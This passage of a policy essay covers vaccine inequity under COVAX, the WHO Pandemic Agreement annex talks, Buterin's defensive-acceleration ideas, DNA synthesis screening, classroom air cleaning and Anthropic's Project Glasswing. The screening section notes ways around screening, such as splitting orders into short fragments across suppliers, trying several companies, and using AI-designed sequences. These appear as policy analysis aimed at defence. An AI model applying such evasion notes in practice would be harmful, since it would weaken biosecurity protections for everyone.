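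A joint buyer such as COVAX has bargaining power only if its members buy through it, but rich countries that joined COVAX also signed their own contracts. COVAX also had trouble raising cash in 2020, so it bid late against governments with far more money. Pfizer agreed to sell it only 40 million doses and had delivered little more than a million by mid-May 2021.

The first COVAX shipment abroad reached Ghana on 24 February 2021. By early April the scheme had delivered 38 million doses to 100 countries, though it had originally expected to deliver up to 100 million by the end of March. Its total for the year was 957 million, less than half the target, according to *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*. COVAX had to reserve about a fifth of those doses for high-income countries, which also had contracts with it. Most of the doses for poorer countries arrived late in the year.

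Itad's *COVAX Facility and COVAX AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (2023), an evaluation for Gavi, concluded that COVAX's designers had not involved poorer countries enough and had been too optimistic about how rich countries and manufacturers would behave. It advised planners to assume that rich countries will put themselves first again, and to focus on the countries least able to buy for themselves.

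COVAX vaccines still averted an estimated 2.7 million deaths in the 92 countries by the end of 2022, according to modelling by Imperial College London reported in Health Policy Watch's *COVAX Vaccines Helped Avert 2.7 Million COVID Deaths*. In low-income countries, COVAX doses prevented three-quarters of the deaths that vaccines averted. COVAX generally paid the lowest prices on the market, and donors gave it more than $12 billion.

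### Deaths averted and deaths that more doses would have averted

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, by another Imperial College team (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022), estimates how many lives vaccines saved in 185 countries and territories between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. It excludes China. The table gives the results by World Bank income group.

| Income group | Fully vaccinated by 8 December 2021 | Deaths averted per 10,000 people | Deaths averted per 10,000 doses |
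|---|---|---|---|
| High | 68.8% | 66.2 | 46.1 |
| Upper-middle | 50.1% | 37.0 | 33.7 |
| Lower-middle | 29.8% | 22.2 | 29.7 |
| Low | 3.6% | 2.7 | 26.2 |

The team simulated 2021 without vaccines. For each country, they fitted a model of the epidemic to the record of deaths to estimate how many people each infected person would have infected at each point in the year if nobody had been immune. They then reran the model with the same rate of transmission but no vaccines. They estimated that 31.4 million people would have died without vaccines, and that vaccination prevented 19.8 million of those deaths, or 63 per cent.

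The choice of which deaths to count matters a good deal when comparing rich and poor countries. The headline result uses excess deaths, meaning deaths from any cause above the number expected in a normal year. Many poor countries do not register most deaths, so Watson and colleagues filled the gaps with modelled estimates. In low-income countries, vaccines averted about 180,000 deaths by this measure, but only about 20,000 when the estimate is based on officially reported Covid-19 deaths. The worldwide total based on reported deaths is 14.4 million.

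The model also assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. Britain relaxed its restrictions in 2021 because most adults were vaccinated, and would have been unlikely to do so otherwise. The model therefore probably overstates the benefit of vaccines in countries that reopened, many of them rich. This assumption affects the gap in deaths averted but not the gap in vaccination rates.

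Watson and colleagues then estimated how many more deaths would have been averted if poorer countries had received more doses. Forty-one countries missed COVAX's 20 per cent target. Meeting it would have averted another 156,900 deaths, just over half of them in low-income countries. Ninety-six countries and territories missed WHO's more ambitious target of 40 per cent in every country. Meeting it would have averted another 599,300 deaths, including 200,000 in low-income countries, where it would have more than doubled the number of lives saved.

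These figures do not measure the deaths that hoarding caused. The simulation gives poorer countries extra doses without taking any from richer ones, where some of those doses also saved lives. It also multiplies each country's actual roll-out by a constant, so a campaign that started in the summer still starts in the summer. Supplying the same doses earlier would probably have saved more people. (WHO and Gavi helped to fund the study, but they had no part in designing it or analysing the results.)

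The extra doses also bring diminishing returns. To meet the 20 per cent target, low-income countries as a group would have had to vaccinate about three and a half times as many people, but deaths averted would have risen by only 45 per cent. This is probably because, in the model, the first doses go to health workers and the oldest people, so later doses go to people at lower risk. If so, the few doses a country needs for its most vulnerable people prevent far more deaths per dose than the rest.

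### When doses stopped being scarce

The shortage ended in 2022. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), commissioned by the agencies that ran COVAX, found that supply had limited the scheme until then, mainly because it relied heavily on one source. COVAX then had more vaccine than countries could use, partly because it had accepted large donations. It renegotiated orders to avoid waste. Yet 34 countries had vaccination rates below 10 per cent when the agencies set up a new partnership that year to help them. At the end of 2022, only about 22 per cent of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose.

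By then the obstacles were delivery and demand. A vaccination campaign needs refrigerated storage, transport, trained staff and people who want the vaccine. Watson and colleagues list both hesitancy and lack of supply among the reasons for low uptake in many countries. The coverage figures do not distinguish people who refused a dose from those who never had a clinic within reach.

Late supply also made delivery harder. Some doses reached COVAX countries unpredictably and close to their expiry dates, which left health ministries little time to organise a campaign. A country's slow roll-out in 2022 is therefore poor evidence that it could not have used doses in early 2021, especially the small number needed for its health workers and elderly people. The slow roll-out does show that a country needs enough nurses and refrigerators to use the vaccine it is sent.

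Some countries paid for Covid-19 vaccine delivery with existing health-system money. Gavi allowed this without adding funds to protect routine immunisation, and Itad found some evidence that routine immunisation then became a lower priority in some places.

### Should a government vaccinate its own people first?

Most governments that could put their own citizens first for vaccines did so, and there is a serious case for it. A government has duties toward its citizens that it does not have toward other people. Its citizens elect and fund it, and many had lived under its lockdowns in 2020. Voters whose parents died while their government shipped vaccine abroad would have had reason to feel betrayed.

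Rich countries also paid to develop and produce the vaccines, and took the risk that they would fail. If their advance orders led firms to expand production sooner, some of the doses that poorer countries later received were made because rich countries wanted to be first. Similarly, a country that pays to keep a domestic vaccine plant running between pandemics expects to use it in an emergency, and might not pay if it had to send most of the output elsewhere.

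The duty to citizens is strongest for the first doses, though, and weakens as the people at greatest risk are protected. Suppose a vaccine cuts the risk of dying by 90 per cent. Vaccinating a million people who each have a 1 in 200 chance of dying in the next year would prevent 4,500 of 5,000 expected deaths. Vaccinating a million young adults whose risk is 1 in 20,000 would prevent 45. A government may value its own citizens' lives more than foreigners' lives, but few people would defend valuing them a hundred times more.

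Watson and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.3 per cent of the world's population, or roughly 340 million people, had received a booster by December 2021. Low-income countries had received only 73 million doses of any kind.

An equal share for every country would not have saved the most lives either. The average dose averted more deaths in high-income countries than in low-income ones, partly because rich countries had more of the most effective vaccines. They also have older populations, and Covid-19 killed mostly older people. The case for sharing is therefore much stronger for doses that rich countries gave to low-risk citizens than for those they gave to nursing home residents.

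Advocates of sharing also appeal to self-interest. A virus that keeps spreading in unvaccinated countries can produce new variants, which reach everyone. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of WHO, told negotiators in November 2026 that a threat anywhere "can become a threat everywhere" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

The weakest-link argument works better for smallpox or polio than for Covid-19. The Covid-19 vaccines protected people well against severe illness but only mildly against infection. Watson and colleagues attribute 79 per cent of the deaths averted to the direct protection of vaccinated people, and the rest to slower spread and less crowded hospitals. A rich country could therefore get most of the benefit while the virus circulated elsewhere. The Delta variant spread around the world after a terrible wave in India, but few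 people anywhere had been vaccinated by then, so fairer sharing would probably not have prevented the wave. Self-interest gives rich countries a reason to share some vaccine, but the lives saved abroad are a stronger reason.

### The bargain in the Pandemic Agreement

WHO's member states tried to agree in advance on the order in which countries would get supplies in the next pandemic. In May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty. Under its central bargain, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, which manufacturers need to develop vaccines, tests and treatments, and would get a share of those products in return.

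WHO (2025) drew up the Pandemic Agreement with its members. Under Article 12, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its production, as it is made, during a pandemic emergency. The manufacturer would donate at least 10 per cent of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20 per cent at "affordable prices". WHO would distribute the products according to public health risk and need.

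A fifth of production would have been much more than COVAX delivered. By December 2021, health workers around the world had given about 9.7 billion doses. A fifth of that is about 1.9 billion, twice what COVAX delivered. The gap was proportionally larger in the early months, when a fifth of the first 700 million doses would have been 140 million and COVAX had delivered 38 million. Both calculations assume that every manufacturer had joined and that every government had let the doses leave the country.

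The treaty does not secure either condition. The percentages apply only to manufacturers that take part. Governments only "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate and temporary, so India could probably halt exports again without breaking the agreement. Governments "should avoid" unnecessarily large national stockpiles. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) reports that technology transfer, which could put factories in more countries, was the last dispute to be settled in 2025. The final text leaves it to mutual agreement.

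### Why the annex is unfinished

The agreement left the details of the exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they adopt the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 ratifications, according to *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, a report from CIDRAP, the infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

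Negotiators disagree mainly about when a company becomes obliged to share benefits. In December 2025, more than 80 developing countries submitted draft contracts that manufacturers would have to accept before getting access to a pathogen. During Covid-19, poorer countries shared samples quickly but got vaccines after richer countries did, so they now want to be promised in advance what they will receive in return. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) argues that the annex should not oblige countries to share pathogens while letting the companies that use them decide whether to join.

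*Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the rival designs that the two sides put forward in July 2026. Under the African countries' "federated" model, samples and data stay with the country or region that holds them. A researcher registers once and sends a request through a central catalogue. The analysis then runs where the data are, and only the results leave. A manufacturer must first sign a contract with WHO to set aside 10 per cent of its products as a donation and another 10 per cent for sale at cost.

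Scientists already share sequences through many databases, some of them open to anyone. The European Union's "hybrid" model would keep those routes and vary users' obligations depending on who they are and whether there is an emergency. The EU accepts some binding contracts but objects to imposing full obligations from the earliest stage of research, which it and other industrialised countries say would slow science, burden small companies and encourage users to bypass the system (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*).

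The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, complained that the annex was "ideologically driven" and called the developing countries' approach transactional (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). Indonesia replied a few days later that it was not unusual to want to know what each side had committed to (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

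James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that both sides are relying on the wrong source of leverage. A company can often get a pathogen or its sequence elsewhere, he says, so a country that controls one sample has little power over the company. Tracing which sequence a company used may also be impractical. He proposes that governments instead enforce sharing when a manufacturer seeks approval to sell its product.

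Love is probably right that approval gives governments more leverage, because a company needs it to sell a vaccine. But manufacturers care most about approval in the largest and richest markets. His plan would require the governments there to withhold a vaccine from their own citizens until the company agreed to share it with other countries. Their conduct in 2021 gives little reason to expect that during an emergency, though they might enforce a requirement that companies had to meet beforehand. Pakistan, speaking for countries in its region, defended the link to samples by arguing that countries will share them quickly and confidently if they can see what they get in return.

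Negotiators have not settled which pathogens the annex covers either. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the draft applied to any pathogen that could spread steadily among people and cause a pandemic emergency. This definition does not depend on a pathogen's origin, so it would include engineered pathogens as well as natural ones.

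The talks missed their original deadline of May 2026, and WHO's members extended them by a year. The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 without agreement on the annex. Member states now aim to have it ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even if they succeed, 60 countries must still ratify the agreement before any manufacturer has to set aside a dose under it.

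## Defensive acceleration, DNA screening and clean indoor air

Under the Pandemic Agreement, WHO would still have to decide which countries got vaccine first. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather rely on defences that nobody has to hand out. One of his favourite examples is a building with air so clean that viruses can't spread easily, which makes everyone inside safer, whether or not they know about the virus. He calls the wider programme defensive acceleration, or d/acc.

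### Buterin's case for defence

Buterin (2023) wrote *My techno-optimism* in reply to a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen argued for faster technological progress through markets. Buterin agreed that delaying technology does great harm. But he thought some kinds of technology improve the world much more reliably than others, and that companies seeking profit would not automatically build the more reliably beneficial kinds.

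He sorted defensive technologies into four groups. Large-scale physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, such as the Starlink satellites that have kept Ukraine online during the war. Biological defence includes clean air, early detection of outbreaks, tests, masks and vaccines. Cyber defence means secure software and cryptography. He separates information defence from cyber defence because people often disagree about who the attacker is. For example, two political camps may each call the other's posts propaganda. His examples of information defence include Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts.

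In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains why he expects defence to spread power. If attacking is easy, people live in danger until someone strong enough to protect them takes charge, and that protector may never step down. Small communities can protect themselves when defending is easy. He cites as examples Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia whose peoples long stayed outside the control of the states in the valleys. He therefore wants technology that favours the defender without giving central authorities more power.

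Switzerland's mountains, though, protected the Swiss but not people on the plains. A defence can spread power among the people it protects and leave everyone else exposed. Buterin's better examples also assume, mostly implicitly, that a good defence protects people without anyone choosing whom to protect.

He makes the claim most clearly in a story set in 2042. A new virus reaches a city, and most residents do nothing about it because the filters and ventilation in their buildings already slow its spread. The main character has an immune condition, so she carries a pocket air tester and uses an AI assistant to find the safest restaurants. The outbreak is over two months later, although only 60 per cent of people followed the basic advice to mask when a tester beeped and stay home when infected. Clean air protects everyone indoors, but even in this story people with a tester and an assistant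 get more protection.

### Paying for defences as public goods

A company that publishes its designs gives up one of the usual ways to make money from them. Buterin accepts that this makes open defences hard to fund, and notes that the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary. He provides some of the alternative funding himself. His philanthropic fund, Balvi, grew out of a 2021 windfall in the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu and requires grantees to publish their work. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* reports that one grantee, PopVax, was preparing an open-source Covid-19 vaccine for clinical trials in Australia. In January 2026, according to ForkLog, Buterin set aside 16,384 ether, Ethereum's currency, for open and verifiable software and hardware. That was worth about $22 million at early December prices.

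He doesn't want the field to depend on rich patrons. One alternative that he has helped to develop is quadratic funding, in which a sponsor tops up small donations according to a formula. If n people give a project c₁, c₂, … cₙ, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one person gives the whole $100, the sponsor adds nothing. The formula therefore gives more to projects that many people value, even if none of those people is rich. When the sponsor's money runs short, its contribution to each project shrinks.

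Buterin concedes that the method can become a popularity contest. Projects have to campaign for donors, and a dull piece of software that many other programs depend on may get nothing. In his newer scheme, deep funding, jurors make small comparisons, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models estimate the many comparisons the jurors had no time for, and the models that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight.

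Both methods pay people to create a defence, but neither formula covers what a school would spend to buy a filter, fit it and replace it every year. This may be a small problem for a vaccine recipe or a piece of software, because the first copy costs far more than the next. It is a bigger problem for clean indoor air, because most of the cost comes from equipping and maintaining each building.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

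Researchers can order genes online by sending a sequence to a DNA company, and the physical DNA arrives by post, sometimes within days. The same service could supply pieces of a dangerous virus. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026), an overview for the training organisation BlueDot Impact, puts the cost of synthesising a pathogen at under $100,000.

Screening software compares each ordered DNA sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and a biologist looks at any match, since harmless microbes share a lot of DNA with dangerous ones. The company also checks who the customer is and, for a risky sequence, why they need it. It can then fill, refuse or report the order.

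DNA screening fits d/acc awkwardly. It favours defenders, but someone in authority must decide which sequences are dangerous and which customers are legitimate. Its benefits spread very widely, though. A company that refuses to make smallpox DNA for a terrorist protects people on every continent, and it cannot limit that protection to those who paid.

Screening was voluntary in the United States until 5 November 2026, when the government published a national policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, describes the main terms. Researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from government-approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders of 50 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) or more. The rules take effect in stages over the 340 days to October 2027.

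Several experts whom 王 cites welcomed the policy but listed ways around it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said that an attacker could order many shorter fragments from different companies and join them. The policy also leaves out researchers without federal money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies only within the United States and only to new benchtop machines, while many older ones remain in use. She added that scientists can modify a pathogen without synthesising it from scratch. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has to make the policy work but doesn't have enough money to do it.

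Only Congress can extend the DNA screening requirement beyond federal grantees. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the text of such a law already exists.

Britain issued voluntary DNA screening guidance for buyers and sellers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025, which need approval from the European Parliament and the member states to become law. China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 requires buyers of certain equipment and biological materials to register them so that officials can trace them, but it doesn't specify how a DNA company should check an order.

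American screening rules may also influence companies abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies will have a commercial reason to screen if they must do so to sell in the United States. That incentive should work on a large exporter, but it is much weaker for a small firm that supplies universities in its own country. Even an exporter might screen only the orders that American rules cover.

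### How good is partial coverage?

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen, has long said that they account for about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. But an attacker needs only one company that doesn't screen. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for the share of companies rather than the share of capacity. Their organisation, the funder Sentinel Bio, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers of DNA and benchtop machines to screen by 2030. It also wants 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences when testers pose as attackers.

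If protection is only as strong as the laxest supplier, even meeting both targets would achieve little. Monrad and colleagues therefore add a condition they call strategic ambiguity, which means that outsiders should not be able to tell which suppliers are lax.

Suppose 80 per cent of DNA synthesis companies screen their orders, and each of those catches a dangerous order nine times in ten. An attacker who knows which companies don't screen can always get an order through. One who has to pick at random has a 72 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.9) of being caught on the first order. If attackers don't know where the gaps are, protection depends on the average company instead of the worst one.

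DNA screening works only if a refusal has consequences. If each company had a 72 per cent chance of refusing a dangerous order, someone who could try five at random without the police following up would get at least one order through about 81 per cent of the time (1 − 0.72⁵). Companies therefore need to report suspicious orders, and police need to act on the reports. Poor countries with a supplier that doesn't screen orders would also benefit, but so would an attacker who found a supplier advertising that it requires no paperwork.

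AI weakens the first check. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* warns that people can use biological AI tools to evade screening, and describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that watermarks AI-designed proteins. A watermark helps a DNA company recognise a design only if the owner of the AI tool has chosen to include one.

### Who carries the cost of screening

Much of the cost of DNA screening is the same however many orders a company handles. A specialist paid $100,000 a year to review matches adds $1 to the cost of each order at a company with 100,000 orders a year, and $100 at a company with 1,000. The smaller company may leave the market, ignore the rules or send its customers to a larger rival.

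Free software reduces this burden. Two non-profits, IBBIS and SecureDNA, already give screening tools away, but someone still has to review the matches. Hopkins recommends building an industry of outside screening firms, which would let small suppliers share reviewers. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. A large supplier could accept expensive rules if they drove out its competitors.

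Customer checks are likely to be hardest on researchers in poorer countries. A scientist at a new laboratory in Malawi may need DNA to study a local outbreak but lack the institutional email address and list of publications that a scientist at a famous university can use to prove who she is. There don't seem to be good figures on how often legitimate customers give up. Monrad and colleagues make cheap, easy access for legitimate customers one of their 2030 conditions, so Sentinel Bio recognizes the danger. The target would be more useful if suppliers published refusal rates and waiting times by country.

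### Cleaning the air in a room

If DNA screening fails, a dangerous virus can spread through shared indoor air. Ventilation replaces that air, filters remove particles from it, and ultraviolet light disables viruses in it. Older ultraviolet systems shine above people's heads. Newer far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates skin, so they can light the whole room, though they produce some ozone.

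Engineers often measure ventilation in air changes per hour, the volume of clean air supplied each hour divided by the volume of the room. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advises at least five. The Wells-Riley equation gives a rough estimate of the risk to each person sharing a room with one infected person:

P = 1 − e^(−qbt/Q).

Here q is the number of infectious doses the sick person breathes out each hour, b the volume of air each person inhales per hour, t the time in hours and Q the volume of clean air supplied per hour. In this example, a classroom of 200 cubic metres holds 25 susceptible pupils for a six-hour day. The assumed values are 50 for q and half a cubic metre for b.

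| Air changes per hour | Risk for each pupil | Expected infections |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 7.8 |
| 6 | 12% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 7% | 1.8 |

The first four extra air changes prevent about five infections, and the next four prevent about one. A purifier therefore prevents the most infections in the stuffiest room. A government trying to prevent the most infections would start with crowded, badly ventilated buildings, which poorer people are more likely to use. A market would instead put purifiers wherever people could afford them.

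The equation assumes that air mixes evenly and ignores infection at close range, so its predictions need checking against field evidence. In 1942 the engineer William Wells and his colleagues reported on a measles outbreak at schools near Philadelphia. About 13 per cent of susceptible pupils in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps caught measles, compared with about 54 per cent in classrooms without them. Later trials in other schools found much less benefit, probably in part because the pupils also shared school buses, which had no lamps. A study of more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy's Marche region during the Covid-19 pandemic found at least 74 per cent less infection in those with mechanical ventilation. However, the study was observational, and only 316 of the classrooms had the equipment. A small randomised trial of air filters in residents' bedrooms in Australian care homes found no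 clear fall in respiratory infections overall.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a filter protects people only while they are in the room with it, and most people spend the day in several rooms.

### When clean air protects people outside the room

Fewer infections in one building also mean fewer sick people carrying the virus elsewhere. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) roughly estimates that better air might cut transmission by a factor of four, instant notice of infection by a factor of three, and simple boosts to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he says would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

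His figures assume wide adoption. Suppose only the air improves, and a share p of transmission would normally happen in the rooms that have clean air. If each case would otherwise infect R₀ others, it now infects

R = R₀ × (1 − p + p/4).

For a disease with an R₀ of 3, cleaning the air in half the rooms leaves R at about 1.9, and the epidemic keeps growing. R falls below 1 only when more than 89 per cent of rooms have clean air. For a milder disease with an R₀ of 1.5, 44 per cent is enough. Above the threshold, people who never enter a clean room also benefit, because outbreaks die out before reaching them.

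The formula also assumes that everyone mixes. If the richer half of a city lived, worked and studied entirely in clean rooms and never met the poorer half, an R₀ of 3 would give an R of 0.75 in the richer half and 3 in the poorer half. The poorer half would get no protection, even though half the city's rooms were clean. Real cities fall between full mixing and full separation, and cleaners and bus drivers are more likely than office workers to cross between the two halves.

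### The price of a purifier and a respirator

Clean air is cheap for a rich country. Two good portable purifiers can supply the 800 cubic metres of clean air an hour needed to raise the example classroom from two to six air changes. If each purifier costs $200 and lasts five years, and filters and electricity for both cost $120 a year, the total is $200 a year, or $8 a pupil. According to World Bank and UNESCO figures, annual education spending is about $8,500 per child in high-income countries and about $55 in low-income ones. The purifiers would therefore take 0.1 per cent of a school's budget in a high-income country and 15 per cent in a low-income one. The poorer school may also have no reliable electricity, although in a warm climate open windows can supply much of the clean air for free.

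Each respirator protects one person. An N95, the common disposable type, filters out at least 95 per cent of test particles, but some air leaks in around the edges. US workplace rules assume that a properly fitted half-mask reduces the wearer's exposure tenfold. Reusable rubber models cost more but last much longer. At $40 each, respirators for ten million essential workers would cost $400 million, a modest sum for a large rich country.

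Somebody has to buy respirators before the emergency. In March 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95s, and officials estimated that the country might need up to 3.5 billion masks in a severe pandemic. Once everyone wants a respirator, it is as scarce as a vaccine was in early 2021, and whoever holds the stock decides who gets one. Other people gain a little when a nurse or a water engineer has one, because she can keep working and is less likely to infect them.

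### What critics say, and what Buterin answers

Many defensive technologies can also help an attacker. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes DNA synthesis as dual-use. Buterin accepts that the line between defensive and offensive technology is blurred, but thinks it is still worth drawing. The problem is more serious in biology than his answer suggests. In his 2042 story, any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. That would have helped countries that waited for exports in 2021, but it would also give many more people the tools for making genetic material that DNA screening is meant to monitor. Local vaccine production and tight screening can coexist only if the machines themselves check what they are asked to make.

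Other critics doubt that there is time to build up defences gradually, since powerful AI may arrive within a few years. Buterin calls this the strongest objection to his first essay. Scharfman and Strahle add that AI can help design a pathogen much faster than anyone can build physical protection against it. Buterin answers that slowing AI can also help. He would support legal liability for harm and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

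One of his liability proposals would make the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would push everyone to improve their security, and he expects such owners to be better able to pay than individual users of AI. Large cloud companies could pay, but a rural hospital with one technician could not, and it would face a lawsuit because it couldn't afford better security.

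The most serious gap is adoption. Buterin admits that many of his countermeasures are technically feasible but unrealistic to deploy quickly. But he is responding to *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI transforms the economy by 2030, and he argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by then, the second-strongest can install lamps and filters in buildings. Someone would still have to decide which buildings come first. Buterin thinks universal adoption of tools that resist AI persuasion would be very difficult, so in a short crisis it may be enough for politicians, civil servants and key programmers to have them. That may well be sensible, but it means choosing whom to protect.

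His more recent writing takes unequal access more seriously. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, opposes letting a small group in one country decide who becomes a "second-class, first-class and business-class citizen". According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he also doubts that a national scheme for sharing AI's wealth would give people abroad any enforceable claim. His alternative includes publicly available models and defences spread across many places. Open access removes the barriers of secrecy and licence fees, but users must still pay for electricity and technicians.

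### Designing for people who did not pay

Protection reaches more people when they have to do less to get it. DNA screening requires nothing of the people it protects, and filtered classroom air requires only that pupils attend. Someone who relies on a respirator has to own one, fit it and keep it on around infected people. Some of those who need protection drop out at each step, much as some flood victims in Houston did when faced with FEMA's forms. This is the best argument for what Buterin calls "armor the sheep," which means building protection into the surroundings instead of hunting for each attacker.

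Automatic protection still needs someone to pay for its upkeep. A donor can buy air purifiers for a school, but two years later the filters may be clogged with dust. NIST faces the same problem with DNA screening because it was given the duty before the funding for it. A defence meant for people who can't pay should come with a budget for filters, repairs and staff.

It also matters where these protections go first. Helping the laxest DNA suppliers screen orders adds more safety than asking the best ones to improve. For clean air, the best early sites are crowded indoor spaces where people from different parts of a city mix, such as buses, clinics and public schools. In both cases, someone has to choose who gets help first. Buterin is right that clean air protects everyone in a room, but a landlord, a school board or a ministry decides which rooms get it.

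Building codes can take some of that choice away from individual owners. Buterin's model for clean air is the water engineering that defeated cholera in the nineteenth century, when cities treated the supply instead of asking each household to boil its own. A ventilation standard for new schools and offices would work similarly, and tenants would probably pay for part of it through rent. It would not help old buildings unless grants paid to refit them, or informal settlements that no inspector visits.

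## Project Glasswing and the June 2026 order against foreign users

A repair to widely used software protects people who did not ask for it. In early April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, started Project Glasswing, a programme built on that idea. It let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the model too risky to release widely because criminals could use it to attack software. It wanted its partners to find and fix the flaws first.

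Policy researchers call this differential access, which means giving chosen defenders a powerful AI system before, or instead of, the general public. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed that developers restrict access more tightly as capabilities become more dangerous. They would promote low-risk tools to as many defenders as possible, check the identity and purpose of anyone who wanted a riskier one, and give the most dangerous capabilities only to vetted defenders. The institute wanted some defenders to have even these because attackers will probably get something similar eventually. Glasswing was close to the strictest of these arrangements.

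### How Anthropic chose its partners

The launch partners were mostly large American technology firms. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among them, along with the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software.

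On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. They included operators in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors that had few members in the first group. Many were vendors, meaning companies or non-profits whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose them because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

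That test measures how many people an attack could reach, but not how badly each would be hurt or how well the organisation can already defend itself. A flaw in a phone's operating system easily passes, but a flaw in the booking system of a district hospital with 200,000 patients fails, even if losing the system for a month would lead to deaths. Only about sixteen countries have at least 100 million inhabitants, so a national water company almost anywhere else would have too few customers to pass. Anthropic evidently made exceptions, since it claimed the figure only for "most" partners.

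Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The announcement doesn't list them, but they are clearly there because anyone who broke into a partner's network might be able to use Mythos Preview for the kind of attacks the programme was meant to prevent. Like the credit checks on disaster loans in Houston, the requirements protect the programme but often turn away those in the most trouble, because organisations with weak security can't get access.

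Anthropic said that by early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That total doesn't show how many of the flaws the partners had repaired, or how many an attacker would otherwise have found. Anthropic described checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck.

Ten thousand flaws split among 50 partners is about 200 each. If a skilled engineer needs a day to confirm and repair one, each partner has nearly a year's work for one person. Google can spare an engineer for that long, but a volunteer who maintains popular free software in the evenings doesn't have the time.

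The model may cost less than the engineer. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, the version that followed in June, cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) That was less than half the price of Mythos Preview. With Mythos 5, a scan that read a billion tokens of code and wrote 100 million in reply would cost $15,000. An organisation that passes the selection and the security checks still needs staff who can act on what the model finds.

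### Which countries had partners

Anthropic did not publish a list of countries. "We're not disclosing the specific organizations or the list of countries publicly," it told IDM, an Australian trade magazine. The Financial Times obtained a list from a person familiar with the matter. According to Capital Brief, an Australian business news site that summarised the report, the second group included organisations from:

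- Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which share intelligence with the United States;
- Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland;
- India, Japan and South Korea.

NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom also got access. The newspaper's list of 15 countries includes none in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East, and India is the only one that is not a high-income country. At least one country may be missing from the list, since Anthropic spoke of "more than 15".

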